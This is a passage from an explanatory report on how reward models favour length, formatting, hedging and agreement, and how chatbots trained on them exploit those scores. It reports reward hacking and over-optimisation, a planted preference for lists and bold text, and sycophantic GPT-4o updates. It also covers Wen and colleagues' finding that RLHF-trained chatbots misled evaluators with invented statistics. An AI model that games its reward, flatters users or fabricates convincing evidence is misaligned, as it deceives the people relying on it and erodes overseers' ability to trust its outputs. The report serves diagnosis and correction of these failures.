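| Reward model | Long correct solution beats wrong one, before | Same, after | Short correct solution beats wrong one, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5% | 75.9% | 78.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0% | 81.4% | 84.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2% | 75.5% | 81.9% |
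| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 75.3% |

Three of the four recovered most of what they had lost. This doesn't prove that the low scores were only a penalty for length, because the projection gives the long and short groups the same average activations on the examples used to build the probe, whatever caused those scores.

On RewardBench 2, the correlation between score and length rose slightly for these four models, most clearly for AllenAI-Llama-8B, where it went from 0.37 to 0.44. Fein and colleagues expected this because the projection was undoing a penalty. A developer who looked only at that correlation would conclude that the correction had failed.

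The projection reduced general performance only slightly. The average RewardBench 2 score across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, with individual changes ranging from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 2.2. The team describe this as statistically no worse than before, but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 points. Five points is roughly the gap between the first and fifth models on the public ranking, so a correction could lower a model by several places and still pass.

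The hedging probe contrasted hedged and direct versions of the same answers, and removing its direction reduced the average penalty for hedging a correct answer to about zero. Before the removal, Skywork-Llama-8B nearly always scored the direct version of a correct MMLU answer higher. Afterward, it did so 65.4% of the time when it could identify the answer as correct and 33.7% of the time when it couldn't. The model had information about its own reliability that a uniform preference for certainty had masked.

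Removing more of the confidence directions does not always help. In another test, the team added a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and recorded which label each reward model preferred. They correlated that choice with whether the model could identify the correct answer. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing them at half strength left the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B unchanged. In that model, the directions evidently contained useful information as well as a bias towards confidence.

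### Why agreement is harder to remove

Fein's team used the same method on sycophancy, with a probe that contrasted replies that agreed with the user's suggestion and replies that gave a different answer. The next table gives results for multiple-choice arithmetic. Wrongful agreement means following a wrong suggestion on a question the reward model had ranked correctly by itself. Rightful agreement means following a correct suggestion on a question it had got wrong. (The earlier behavioural test of correct suggestions used questions that the models could already answer.)

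| Reward model | Wrongful agreement, before | After | Rightful agreement, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86.9% | 78.5% | 61.1% | 24.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59.6% | 42.2% | 69.1% | 24.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2% | 22.3% | 35.3% | 26.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 27.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0% | 46.9% | 50.2% | 29.0% |

Removal modestly reduced wrongful agreement in four models and increased it in the fifth, while rightful agreement fell sharply in most of the five models. On BigBench, wrongful agreement fell further, from 36.5% to 16.0% for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but rightful agreement also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

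A behavioural test can show that a reward model scores agreement with users too highly. These experiments also give internal evidence of entanglement, most directly when the researchers changed one component of the activations and the score lost a useful response to agreement along with a harmful one. In terms of the two-activation example, both kinds of agreement lie largely along the same direction, and the output layer has only one weight for it. Lowering that weight to avoid rewarding flattery of users who are wrong also reduces the reward for agreeing with users who are right.

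A second test supports this reading. The team trained a classifier on the activations to distinguish the two kinds of agreement. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.49 and 0.77, depending on the reward model, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for distinguishing long answers from short ones.

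But other explanations fit too. Part of the loss would occur even in a perfectly disentangled model. When a reward model would get a question wrong on its own, it can reach the correct answer only by following the user's suggestion, so any correction that makes it disregard suggestions will also make it agree less often with users who are right.

The projection may also have impaired more than the models' tendency to agree. If a reward model ignored a correct suggestion but otherwise worked as before, it would return to its own wrong choice, and rightful agreement would be close to zero. The observed rate was 25% to 29%, about what random choice among four options would give. The rise in wrongful agreement for AllenAI-Llama-8B is also hard to explain if the projection removed only agreement. The team's RewardBench 2 results do not cover this direction, so they do not show whether the models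 still ranked ordinary answers well.

Finally, the direction may not represent agreement precisely. A reply that agrees repeats words the user has just written, so the probe could partly be measuring repetition. This probe did not separate deference from correctness, but one built with better contrasts or activations from an earlier layer might.

Fein and colleagues distinguish *low-complexity* biases, which can be removed this way, from *high-complexity* ones, which resist removal. They class length, hedging and answer position as low-complexity, and sycophancy and a preference for the style of particular chatbots as high-complexity. To support the distinction, they removed the direction that the classifier had found and trained a new classifier on what remained. For hedging, the new classifier did only slightly better than guessing (0.52 to 0.56).

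The boundary is less clear for other properties. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the second classifier still reached 0.77 on length but only 0.53 on chatbot style, although length is supposed to be the removable one. Removal also works better in some reward models than in others. Removing the position directions cut the variation in DeBERTa's arithmetic results across option positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 7.7. A developer therefore has to test on each model whether a bias can be removed.

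### Holding individual neurons constant

A developer can alter individual neurons throughout the network instead of a direction that combines all the activations of one layer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) describes one such method, CIRM, which targets five features of an answer: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of its words that also occur in the question.

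CIRM runs 500 examples from the first RewardBench through each reward model and correlates every neuron's activation at the last token with each feature. It then selects the neurons with the highest and lowest correlations for each feature. When the reward model scores a new answer, CIRM replaces each selected neuron's activation with its median over the 500 examples, so these neurons can't contribute to a difference between two answers' scores. In causal terms, the method estimates how the scores would compare if both answers had the same values on these neurons.

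In one published example, FsfairX, a reward model with about seven billion parameters, scored two answers about why leaves change colour. A well-formatted answer attributed the change to a made-up "autumn hormone", while a plain one correctly attributed it to the loss of chlorophyll. FsfairX originally scored the false answer 0.02 points higher, but with CIRM it scored the correct one 0.06 points higher. The original lead was so small that a very small change could reverse it.

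Across whole datasets, the intervention had small and uneven effects. Shinoda and colleagues had each reward model pick the best and worst of five answers to about 60,000 prompts. With GRM, a model of two billion parameters, the best answer was longer than the worst in 54.9% of cases before the intervention and 51.7% after it. Among pairs with different numbers of exclamation marks, the share in which the best answer had more fell from 67.6% to 61.9%. With FsfairX, the best answer was longer in 63.2% of cases before and 63.4% after, so the intervention did not reduce its bias toward long answers. On the RM-Bench pairs in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, GRM's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% and FsfairX's fell from 49.8% to 49.0%.

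Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the number of selected neurons explains the difference. A search over settings selected 21,500 neurons in GRM (1.7% of the total) but only 1,900 in FsfairX (0.085%). The way they chose neurons may also matter. A neuron can correlate strongly with length without affecting the score, so the method may fix many irrelevant neurons. Most of the selected neurons are in early layers, and later layers could recover an answer's length from neurons that the method leaves alone.

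The team also tested whether suppressing format makes chatbots more truthful. They trained two chatbots on preferences labelled by each reward model, with and without CIRM, and tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. Scores improved with CIRM in three of the four combinations of chatbot and reward model, but the changes were small, from −0.3 to +1.0 points.

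### Learned features and their labels

Probes and neuron searches start from a property that someone has chosen. Sparse autoencoders, introduced earlier for finding differences between pairs of answers, can also rewrite a reward model's activations as a few active features out of many thousands. A researcher labels each feature only after reading the texts that activate it. To test whether the reward model uses a feature, the researcher sets it to zero, runs the remaining layers and compares the new score with the old one. If a padded answer leads a plain one by 0.6 points and zeroing a "repeats the question" feature reduces the lead to 0.2, that feature accounts for two thirds of the gap.

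Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used a sparse autoencoder to study safety in reward models with one and three billion parameters. They trained these models on about 102,000 safety-related comparisons, then extracted 16,384 features from the models' activations. To avoid labelling them all, they ranked the features by how much their activity differed between preferred and rejected answers. GPT-4o then rated the top features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and the team kept 32. The highest-ranked feature responds to content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory themes.

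To test causality, the researchers changed the training data instead of the activations. They reversed the labels of a small number of pairs whose two responses differed most in their safety features, then trained new reward models on the changed data. The new models did much worse on safety but almost the same on ordinary chat. The features therefore identify comparisons from which a reward model learns about safety. The experiment doesn't show how much the original model's score depended on any one feature, because the researchers never removed a feature from that model.

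Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the features into the reward model itself. Their design, SARM, takes the first half of a Llama 3 language model and attaches a sparse autoencoder that they had already trained on about a billion tokens of web text. It has 16 times as many features as the layer has activations, and about 0.3% of them can be active at once. The score is then a weighted sum,

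$$r(x, y) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at the last token and $w_i$ is its weight. Zhang and colleagues held the autoencoder fixed while training the weights and the language model's layers on ordinary comparisons. A developer can therefore break any score down into contributions from individual features, like the imaginary list of weights in the first *Frankenstein* table.

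Features that GPT-4o labelled as calculation and programming or as ethical considerations have positive weights, and those it labelled as derogatory language or as harmful advice have negative ones. The largest version of this readable model, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, slightly above the conventional reward models in the team's comparison. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size reduced the score to 68.4%.

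To test whether they could control the score, the team multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety questions and hardly changed for all other answers. Because the score is a weighted sum, changing a weight necessarily changes the score of every answer in which the feature is active. The test was informative because it showed that the feature was mostly active in the intended answers.

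The labels are less reliable than the arithmetic. The texts listed under "ethical considerations" include the stock closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A sentence about code reusability appears under both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". A developer who relied on the "ethical considerations" label might think the model was rewarding moral reflection when it was partly rewarding politeness. Shi and colleagues report that GPT-4o and human annotators gave identical safety ratings to over 80% of 500 features, but it is easier to agree that a feature relates to safety than to describe exactly what activates it.

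### Testing explanations by rewriting the answer

The label of a probe or learned feature is a hypothesis about what changes the score, and researchers can test it by changing the text. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to explanations written by a language model. It doesn't use activations, but the test would apply equally well to probe and feature labels.

The explainer receives a question and two answers that a reward model has scored, then proposes behaviours that might explain the difference in scores, such as restating details the user has given. A second language model adds a proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes only if the first edit raises that answer's score and the second lowers the other's. The team first trained the explainer on examples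 from GPT-4o, then trained it to favour explanations that had passed this test rather than ones that had failed.

They tested it on three reward models, with 300 new pairs and three explanations for each pair. Depending on the reward model and the explainer, 38% to 48% of explanations passed in both directions, compared with 35% to 38% for explanations written directly by GPT-4o. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, independently of the other, 25% would pass. The training helped, but most explanations still failed in at least one direction. The same explanations correctly predicted which of the original answers had scored higher 82% to 92% of the time, so an explanation can predict a reward model's choices well without naming what causes them. A rewrite can also change more than the intended feature, as Reber and colleagues found with typos, so the rewriter will have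 caused some of the passes and failures.

From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, the team identified six behaviours that seemed to raise the score without improving the answer: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's context, straying into related topics, assertive phrasing, and giving precise-looking ranges of uncertainty. They also found that the same model rewards plain answers with little unnecessary commentary, which seems to contradict the finding on padding. The model may reward padding on some questions and plainness on others, in which case a single number for "the effect of length" would average over opposite effects.

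As a further check, the team added these behaviours to rejected answers and retrained the model so that it would learn not to reward them. Its score on a benchmark of exploitable shortcuts rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining with an equal amount of ordinary preference data raised the score to 76.2%, so only about 2.5 points of the gain came from targeting the behaviours.

### Looking for factual accuracy

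None of these studies isolates a feature for factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues say that positively weighted features often reflect factual accuracy, among other behaviours, but none of the ten features they describe is about accuracy, length or layout. Fein's probes cover properties that can make a wrong answer attractive, but not correctness itself. We therefore have no direct measurement of how far accuracy and length share a direction inside a reward model.

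This measurement seems feasible. A developer could collect several hundred pairs of answers that differ in only one fact, like the Mary and Percy sentences. The average difference in activations between the true and false answers would give a candidate direction for accuracy. Computing it from pairs about literature, history and geography, then testing it on chemistry, would help rule out directions that only represent famous names. The true and false answers would also have to be equally common phrases, because a language model assigns higher probability to familiar statements whether or not they are true.

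The developer would then remove the length direction and check whether the score gap between correct and wrong answers changes. They would also remove the accuracy direction and check the gap between padded and plain answers. If neither gap changes, a correction for length should be safe. If the accuracy direction separates true answers from false ones on new subjects but removing it hardly changes the score, the network represents the relevant facts but the output layer doesn't use them. Retraining the output layer on suitable pairs might then be enough. If no direction separates true answers from false ones, the model probably lacks the facts or represents them in a way that a linear probe can't detect. Removing the length direction would then not help it detect factual errors, such as the claim that Percy Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*.

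## What a chatbot learns when trained on the mixed score

Even if the weight a reward model gives to length hardly affects how it ranks two existing answers, it can greatly affect a chatbot trained on the score. Training shifts the chatbot's answers in whatever way raises the score most easily, and adding words is usually easier than getting more facts right.

### Why training enlarges a small weight

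Suppose padding raises an answer's score by 0.1 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this predicts that 52.5% of people prefer the padded answer, a near-even split. But *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that, under the earlier formula for the best policy with a KL penalty, a lead of $\Delta r$ points multiplies an answer's odds against the other answer by $\exp(\Delta r / \beta)$. Singhal and colleagues used $\beta = 0.04$ in their experiments, so a lead of 0.1 points would multiply the odds by about 12. A chatbot that began by writing the two answers equally often would end up padding 92% of the time. Real training stops short of this ideal by an amount that will vary from run to run.

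The size of the weight is only half of the matter, because training can reinforce only those differences that occur among the chatbot's own answers. If a developer starts with a very strong KL penalty and relaxes it, the average score of the best policy at first rises in proportion to the variance of the score among answers to the same question. When accuracy and length vary independently, the share of that early gain that comes from length is

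$$\frac{w_\ell^2 \sigma_\ell^2}{w_a^2\, p(1-p) + w_\ell^2 \sigma_\ell^2}$$

where $w_a$ and $w_\ell$ are the weights on accuracy and length, $\sigma_\ell$ is the standard deviation of length, and $p$ is the chance that the chatbot answers correctly. Take the weights from the earlier *Frankenstein* example, 2.0 points for the right name and 0.4 for every hundred words, with a standard deviation of 150 words. If the chatbot names the right author half the time, length supplies 26% of the early gain. At 90% correct it supplies half, and at 99% correct it supplies 90%. It also supplies 90% if the chatbot is right only 1% of the time, since training then has almost no correct answers to reinforce. Length therefore dominates both on questions the chatbot already knows and on those it doesn't. Accuracy also can't rise above 100%, whereas an answer can keep growing until it reaches the length limit.

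### Best-of-N selection on five answers

Best-of-N selection shows the same effect without training. Suppose a chatbot writes one of five answers to the *Frankenstein* question, at the frequencies shown in the next table. The score uses the same weights, plus 0.5 points for formatting.

| Answer | How often the chatbot writes it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 20 words, plain | 30% | 0.08 |
| Right, 20 words, plain | 40% | 2.08 |
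| Wrong, 520 words, formatted | 8% | 2.58 |
| Right, 220 words, plain | 20% | 2.88 |
| Wrong, 720 words, formatted | 2% | 3.38 |

The next table shows how the selected answer changes with N.

| N | Average score | Average words | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | 114 | 60% |
| 4 | 2.67 | 250 | 78% |
| 16 | 3.01 | 362 | 71% |
| 64 | 3.24 | 583 | 27% |

With four draws, selection mostly removes the short wrong answer, and accuracy improves. With 64, the rare 720-word mistake appears at least once 73% of the time, and it is selected whenever it appears. The selected answer's score rises as the number of draws increases. Selecting by a score that counted only the right name would have produced a correct answer 97% of the time with four draws and almost always with 16.

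Researchers call this *over-optimisation*, which means raising the score after the quality it stands for has begun to fall. Stiennon and colleagues saw it when heavy optimisation made their summaries worse. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* also describes synthetic experiments in which a larger "gold" reward model replaced human judges, and the score used for training kept rising after the gold score had started to fall. A developer who sees only the first two rows of the table would reasonably conclude that the reward model works, and it does for N up to about four.

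### How much of the gain is length

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of real chatbots' gain in score comes from longer answers. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, to fine-tune language models with seven billion parameters against the three reward models described earlier, which had been trained on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. Answers became longer on all three datasets, and scores rose.

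To separate the two changes, the team sorted answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared average scores within each bucket. The gain at equal length is

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\big)$$

where $\bar r_b$ is the average score in bucket $b$, $n_b$ the number of answers in it and $n$ the total. If training had only made the chatbot write longer answers of the kind it already wrote, this sum would be zero.

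| Dataset | Average tokens, before and after | Gain in score | Gain at equal length | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain came from anything other than length. That figure is based on a limited comparison, because training had changed answer lengths so much that few length buckets contained answers from both models. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with a KL penalty three times as strong. Answers then averaged 120 tokens, and 15% of the gain was not due to length, but the total gain was much smaller. The higher share on Stack may be partly because answers there were already close to the length limit before training and had little room to grow.

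The team also replaced the learned reward with a formula that looks at nothing but length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The length-only reward is highest for answers of a target length $L$, which was 156 tokens on WebGPT. Language models judged each trained chatbot's answers against the starting model's on 500 questions. The chatbot trained on the length-only reward won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. The chatbot trained on the learned reward won 58%, 58% and 63% on the same datasets, in that order. The standard error is about 2 points, so none of the differences between the two chatbots is distinguishable from chance.

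A preference for long answers doesn't quite explain the judges' choices. The length-only chatbot averaged 118 tokens on WebGPT, about half as many as the chatbot trained on the learned reward, and did almost as well. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens and a win rate of only 48%. Training for length without a KL penalty gave 167 tokens and 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition, so the chatbot has to reach the target length by writing more descriptively. In one of their published examples, the starting model answered that a magnet can separate paper cups from plastic cups. After training on the learned reward, the chatbot correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then discussed all the other options at length.

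The experiment is strong evidence that these chatbots learned little from the reward model that they would not have learned from a reward based on word count alone. It does not show whether the extra length made the answers better. The team warn that the judges may themselves favour length, so their verdicts cannot show whether people would have preferred the answers. The team also did not measure factual accuracy.

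The reward models date from 2023, and whether training on a reward model lengthens answers depends on what it rewards. When the team trained a chatbot on a reward model for harmlessness, whose scores fell with length, answers did not grow, though they eventually began to look strange in other ways. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models give lower scores to long correct solutions, so training on one of those could shorten answers that need to be long. But Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, still count reward models' bias towards verbosity as a cause of needlessly long answers. With a modified reward, they trained the open model Qwen3-8B to reach about the same reward as ordinary training did, with considerably fewer tokens in its answers. At least some of the length that ordinary training adds is therefore not needed for a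 high score.

### Planting a preference for lists

Singhal's team inferred the cause from reward models that already favoured length. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, instead created a preference for formatting and then examined its effect on the chatbot. They began with about 71,600 comparisons from which they had removed every answer containing bold text or a list. They then added pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, with the formatted answer always labelled as the better one. They trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs of the same kind. A reward model unaffected by formatting would choose the formatted answer about half the time.

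| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Chooses bold text | Chooses lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

About 100 planted pairs were enough to create a clear preference for lists, and about 500 for bold text. (With 200 test pairs the standard error is roughly 3 points, so the step from 57.5% to 61.0% could be chance.)

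So few pairs are enough because the other comparisons contain no lists or bold text and therefore don't determine the weight of either. Ordinary preference data contains many formatted answers, some good and some bad, so a few hundred planted pairs would have less influence. The experiment is therefore a better guide to rare features than to common ones. A phrase or symbol that appears in only a few hundred comparisons can get a large weight if the answers containing it happened to be preferred.

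The team then trained chatbots on a reward model in which they had planted both preferences by including 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs in its training data. They compared PPO with two versions of direct preference optimisation (DPO). In the offline version, the starting model writes all the answers at once, the reward model ranks them, and the chatbot trains on the resulting pairs. In the iterative version, the chatbot writes new answers after each of three rounds.

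| Chatbot | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Win rate, adjusted for length | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares the chatbot's answers with a fixed set of others, roughly doubled or tripled, while mathematics scores rose or fell by a few points. Chatbots trained with iterative DPO or PPO used much more formatting than those trained with offline DPO. Once a chatbot starts to use more bold text, its next batch of answers contains more of it for the reward model to favour, so each round can build on the last. An offline method can choose only among the starting model's answers, which contained almost no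 bold text.

The planted pairs do not explain all of the formatting. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also report on a chatbot that other researchers had trained from the same starting model, with a reward model that nobody had tampered with. That chatbot used bold text in 41.5% of answers and lists in 48.7%. Ordinary preference data can evidently produce as much formatting as a planted preference. The table also does not show that formatting reduced accuracy. Mathematics scores fell under PPO but rose under both versions of DPO, and there was no otherwise identical run with an unbiased reward model for comparison.

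Using the same reward model to pick the best of several answers had a milder effect than training with it. With a chatbot that already tended to format its answers, the share of picked answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as the number of answers to choose from increased, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

### Answers that convince more people without being right more often

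Readers can see a list and discount it, but the problem is harder when training produces mistakes that they find more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using human evaluators on tasks with known answers.

In the question-answering task, a chatbot chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The team trained it with PPO, using a reward model trained on either people's judgements of such arguments or general votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming problems, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The programming results therefore show the effect of training on a weak check rather than on a preference score.

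The team then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question answering, and 10 students with programming experience. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know which version of the chatbot had written it, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in share of outputs people approved | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
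|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three. For the last two columns, the team used only questions that both versions of the chatbot got wrong, so the rise cannot be due to the chatbot failing different questions after training. Evaluators did not put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When the team trained on true correctness instead, the chatbots became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often. That comparison is the best evidence that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

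The untrained chatbot sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, which made its errors easier to spot. After training, its arguments were consistent. Both versions invented evidence, but the trained chatbot's was more convincing. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

Invented statistics change what an answer claims, so they are not style in the sense used so far. The chatbot added false statements, and people approved of the result more often, which is worse than trading accuracy for presentation. A developer who controlled for length, headings and tone would have missed the problem.

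Evaluators had only three minutes with passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, perhaps 3,700 words, which take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. They therefore had to rely heavily on the chatbot's argument, and would presumably have caught more errors with an hour. But Wen and colleagues point out that the people who supply preference votes often spend only about a minute on each. The chatbots were also small, with seven billion parameters, and we can't tell from the study whether larger ones trained on better data do the same.

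### Two accounts from a developer

Developers seldom publish what went wrong in a production model, but OpenAI has done so at least twice. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In a short first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

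OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a fuller explanation. OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals with different weights, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened a primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

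A modest change in the weights of the reward signals could suddenly make training favour flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer and the user-feedback signal adds 3. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery changes the total by $-0.8 + 0.6 = -0.2$ points. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it changes the total by $-0.7 + 0.9 = +0.2$ points, so training pushes the chatbot towards flattery instead of away from it.

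OpenAI did not publish the actual weights, or the result of removing one change at a time, so we can't tell whether the thumbs data alone would have caused the problem. It also didn't say what the primary signal was or whether the update made answers less accurate. OpenAI said more about why nobody stopped the release. Offline tests looked good, and the users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the company relied on the positive results. If the problem comes from what users reward, asking more users whether they like the chatbot will not reveal it.

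OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for style. The company had trained its models to adopt an optional "Nerdy" personality, using a reward signal meant to encourage playful language. That personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins in them. Staff compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the Nerdy signal tended to give higher scores to the answers that contained those words.

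The habit spread beyond the setting where OpenAI had rewarded it. Mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions, and some of the chatbot's answers went back into the training data for later models. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it showed the habit too, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. The account shows that a developer can't assume a reward for style in one setting will affect only that setting, though goblins are harmless and the account doesn't concern factual accuracy. Any developer can copy the comparison within each task, but it isn't a controlled test, since answers that mention goblins may be more playful in other ways.

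### What to plot during a training run

To see whether a chatbot is gaining style at the expense of accuracy, a developer needs a fixed set of questions with known answers that are not in the training data. The chatbot answers them at regular intervals during training, and the developer plots the average reward, the share of correct answers, the average length, and counts of headings, lists and bold text. It is a warning sign if the reward keeps rising while length or formatting moves steadily in one direction and accuracy stalls or falls.

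A policy can exploit a score that favours short answers as well as one that favours long answers. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports an experiment in which the score came from a learned critic, not a preference reward model, and favoured short answers. Among 16,384 answers from the starting model, the shortest tenth scored 0.88 on average and were correct 92% of the time, while answers at the length limit scored 0.13 and were correct 14% of the time. But a policy trained on the score stopped reasoning and cut its answers by 73% within 100 steps. The average reward was 0.19 above the true share of correct answers at first and later 0.70 above it. Accuracy on held-out questions fell by 17 points by step 100 and by 32 points by step 230. The relation between length and correctness broke down once the policy began to exploit it, so the developer has to keep measuring it on the current policy's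 answers.

That score was on the same scale as accuracy, so the widening gap was easy to interpret. A preference score isn't on that scale, but the logistic function converts a difference between two scores into a predicted win rate. In the five-answer example, going from 4 draws to 16 raises the average score by 0.34, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 58%, while accuracy falls from 78% to 71%. That fall would stand out in a test with 1,000 questions, where its standard error is about 2 percentage points, but the developer could easily miss it with 100 questions, where the standard error is about 6.

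When reward, length and accuracy all rise together, the extra words may be making the answers more accurate. Researchers can then use Singhal's bucket method to measure how much of the gain in reward remains at equal length, if enough answers from before and after training have similar lengths. If accuracy is flat, the questions may be too easy, since a chatbot that already gets 99% of them right has little room to improve. The question set should include some that the chatbot gets right about half the time.

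Approval from hurried readers can't replace the accuracy curve, because in Wen's study approval rose while correctness stayed the same. Plotting the two together is still useful. If hurried readers start to approve a larger share of the wrong answers, the chatbot's mistakes are becoming harder to spot, even if it makes no more of them.

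## Correcting a reward model that keeps one score

If tests show that padding raises the score, a developer can change the comparisons, change how the network learns from them, or adjust the finished model's scores. Removing a direction from the activations, as in the probe experiments, is one way to adjust the scores. Most published corrections target length, because a program can count words more easily than it can detect jargon or flattery. Length corrections are hard to get right because the extra words in a longer answer sometimes make it better.

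### Balancing the comparisons by length

If annotators chose the longer answer more often than the shorter one, a developer can discard comparisons until both win equally often. Singhal and colleagues did this separately for each size of length difference, in steps of ten tokens. For example, if pairs whose preferred answer was 20 tokens longer outnumbered pairs whose preferred answer was 20 tokens shorter, they dropped the surplus. The next table compares reward models trained on the full and the balanced data. The correlation is between score and length among eight answers to the same question, averaged over questions.

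| Dataset | Correlation with length, full data | Balanced data | Pairs ranked correctly, full data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70% | 61.9% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80% | 73.1% |

On WebGPT, the balanced model does little better than chance. Always picking the longer answer scores 55.7%, so losing that rule does not obviously explain the 8.9-point drop. Balancing also removes at least a tenth of the WebGPT pairs, and the slightly negative correlation suggests it overcorrected.

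Balancing preference data by length can overcorrect even when annotators don't care about length. Suppose each of 1,000 pairs contains one correct answer, the correct answer is longer in 800 pairs, and annotators choose it 88% of the time whatever its length. The preferred answer is then longer in 728 pairs and shorter in 272, so dropping pairs until the two groups are equal keeps only 272 of the 728.

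| | Correct answer chosen, full data | Correct answer chosen, balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is longer | 704 of 800 (88%) | 263 of 359 (73%) |
| Correct answer is shorter | 176 of 200 (88%) | 176 of 185 (95%) |

Being correct still adds 2.0 to an answer's log-odds of being preferred, but being longer now subtracts 1.0. The reward model learns a penalty for length that no annotator expressed, because in nearly all the discarded pairs a correct answer had beaten a wrong one.

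Balancing hardly changed the correlation on RLCD, and Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that the bias is harder to eliminate there. Balancing the dataset overall doesn't guarantee balance among the pairs that a model learns easily. But RLCD's longer answers may also be better for reasons other than length, in which case some correlation should remain.

The effect on chatbots was just as uneven. On Stack, responses from a chatbot trained with the balanced reward model averaged 148 tokens, compared with 257 for one trained in the ordinary way, and won 57% of comparisons judged by language models. On RLCD, they averaged 82 tokens instead of 94 and won only 44%. Balancing makes most sense for a developer who has training comparisons to spare and has checked facts, as in the 200-pair test described earlier, and found that annotators reward length itself.

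### Adding pairs with the same content

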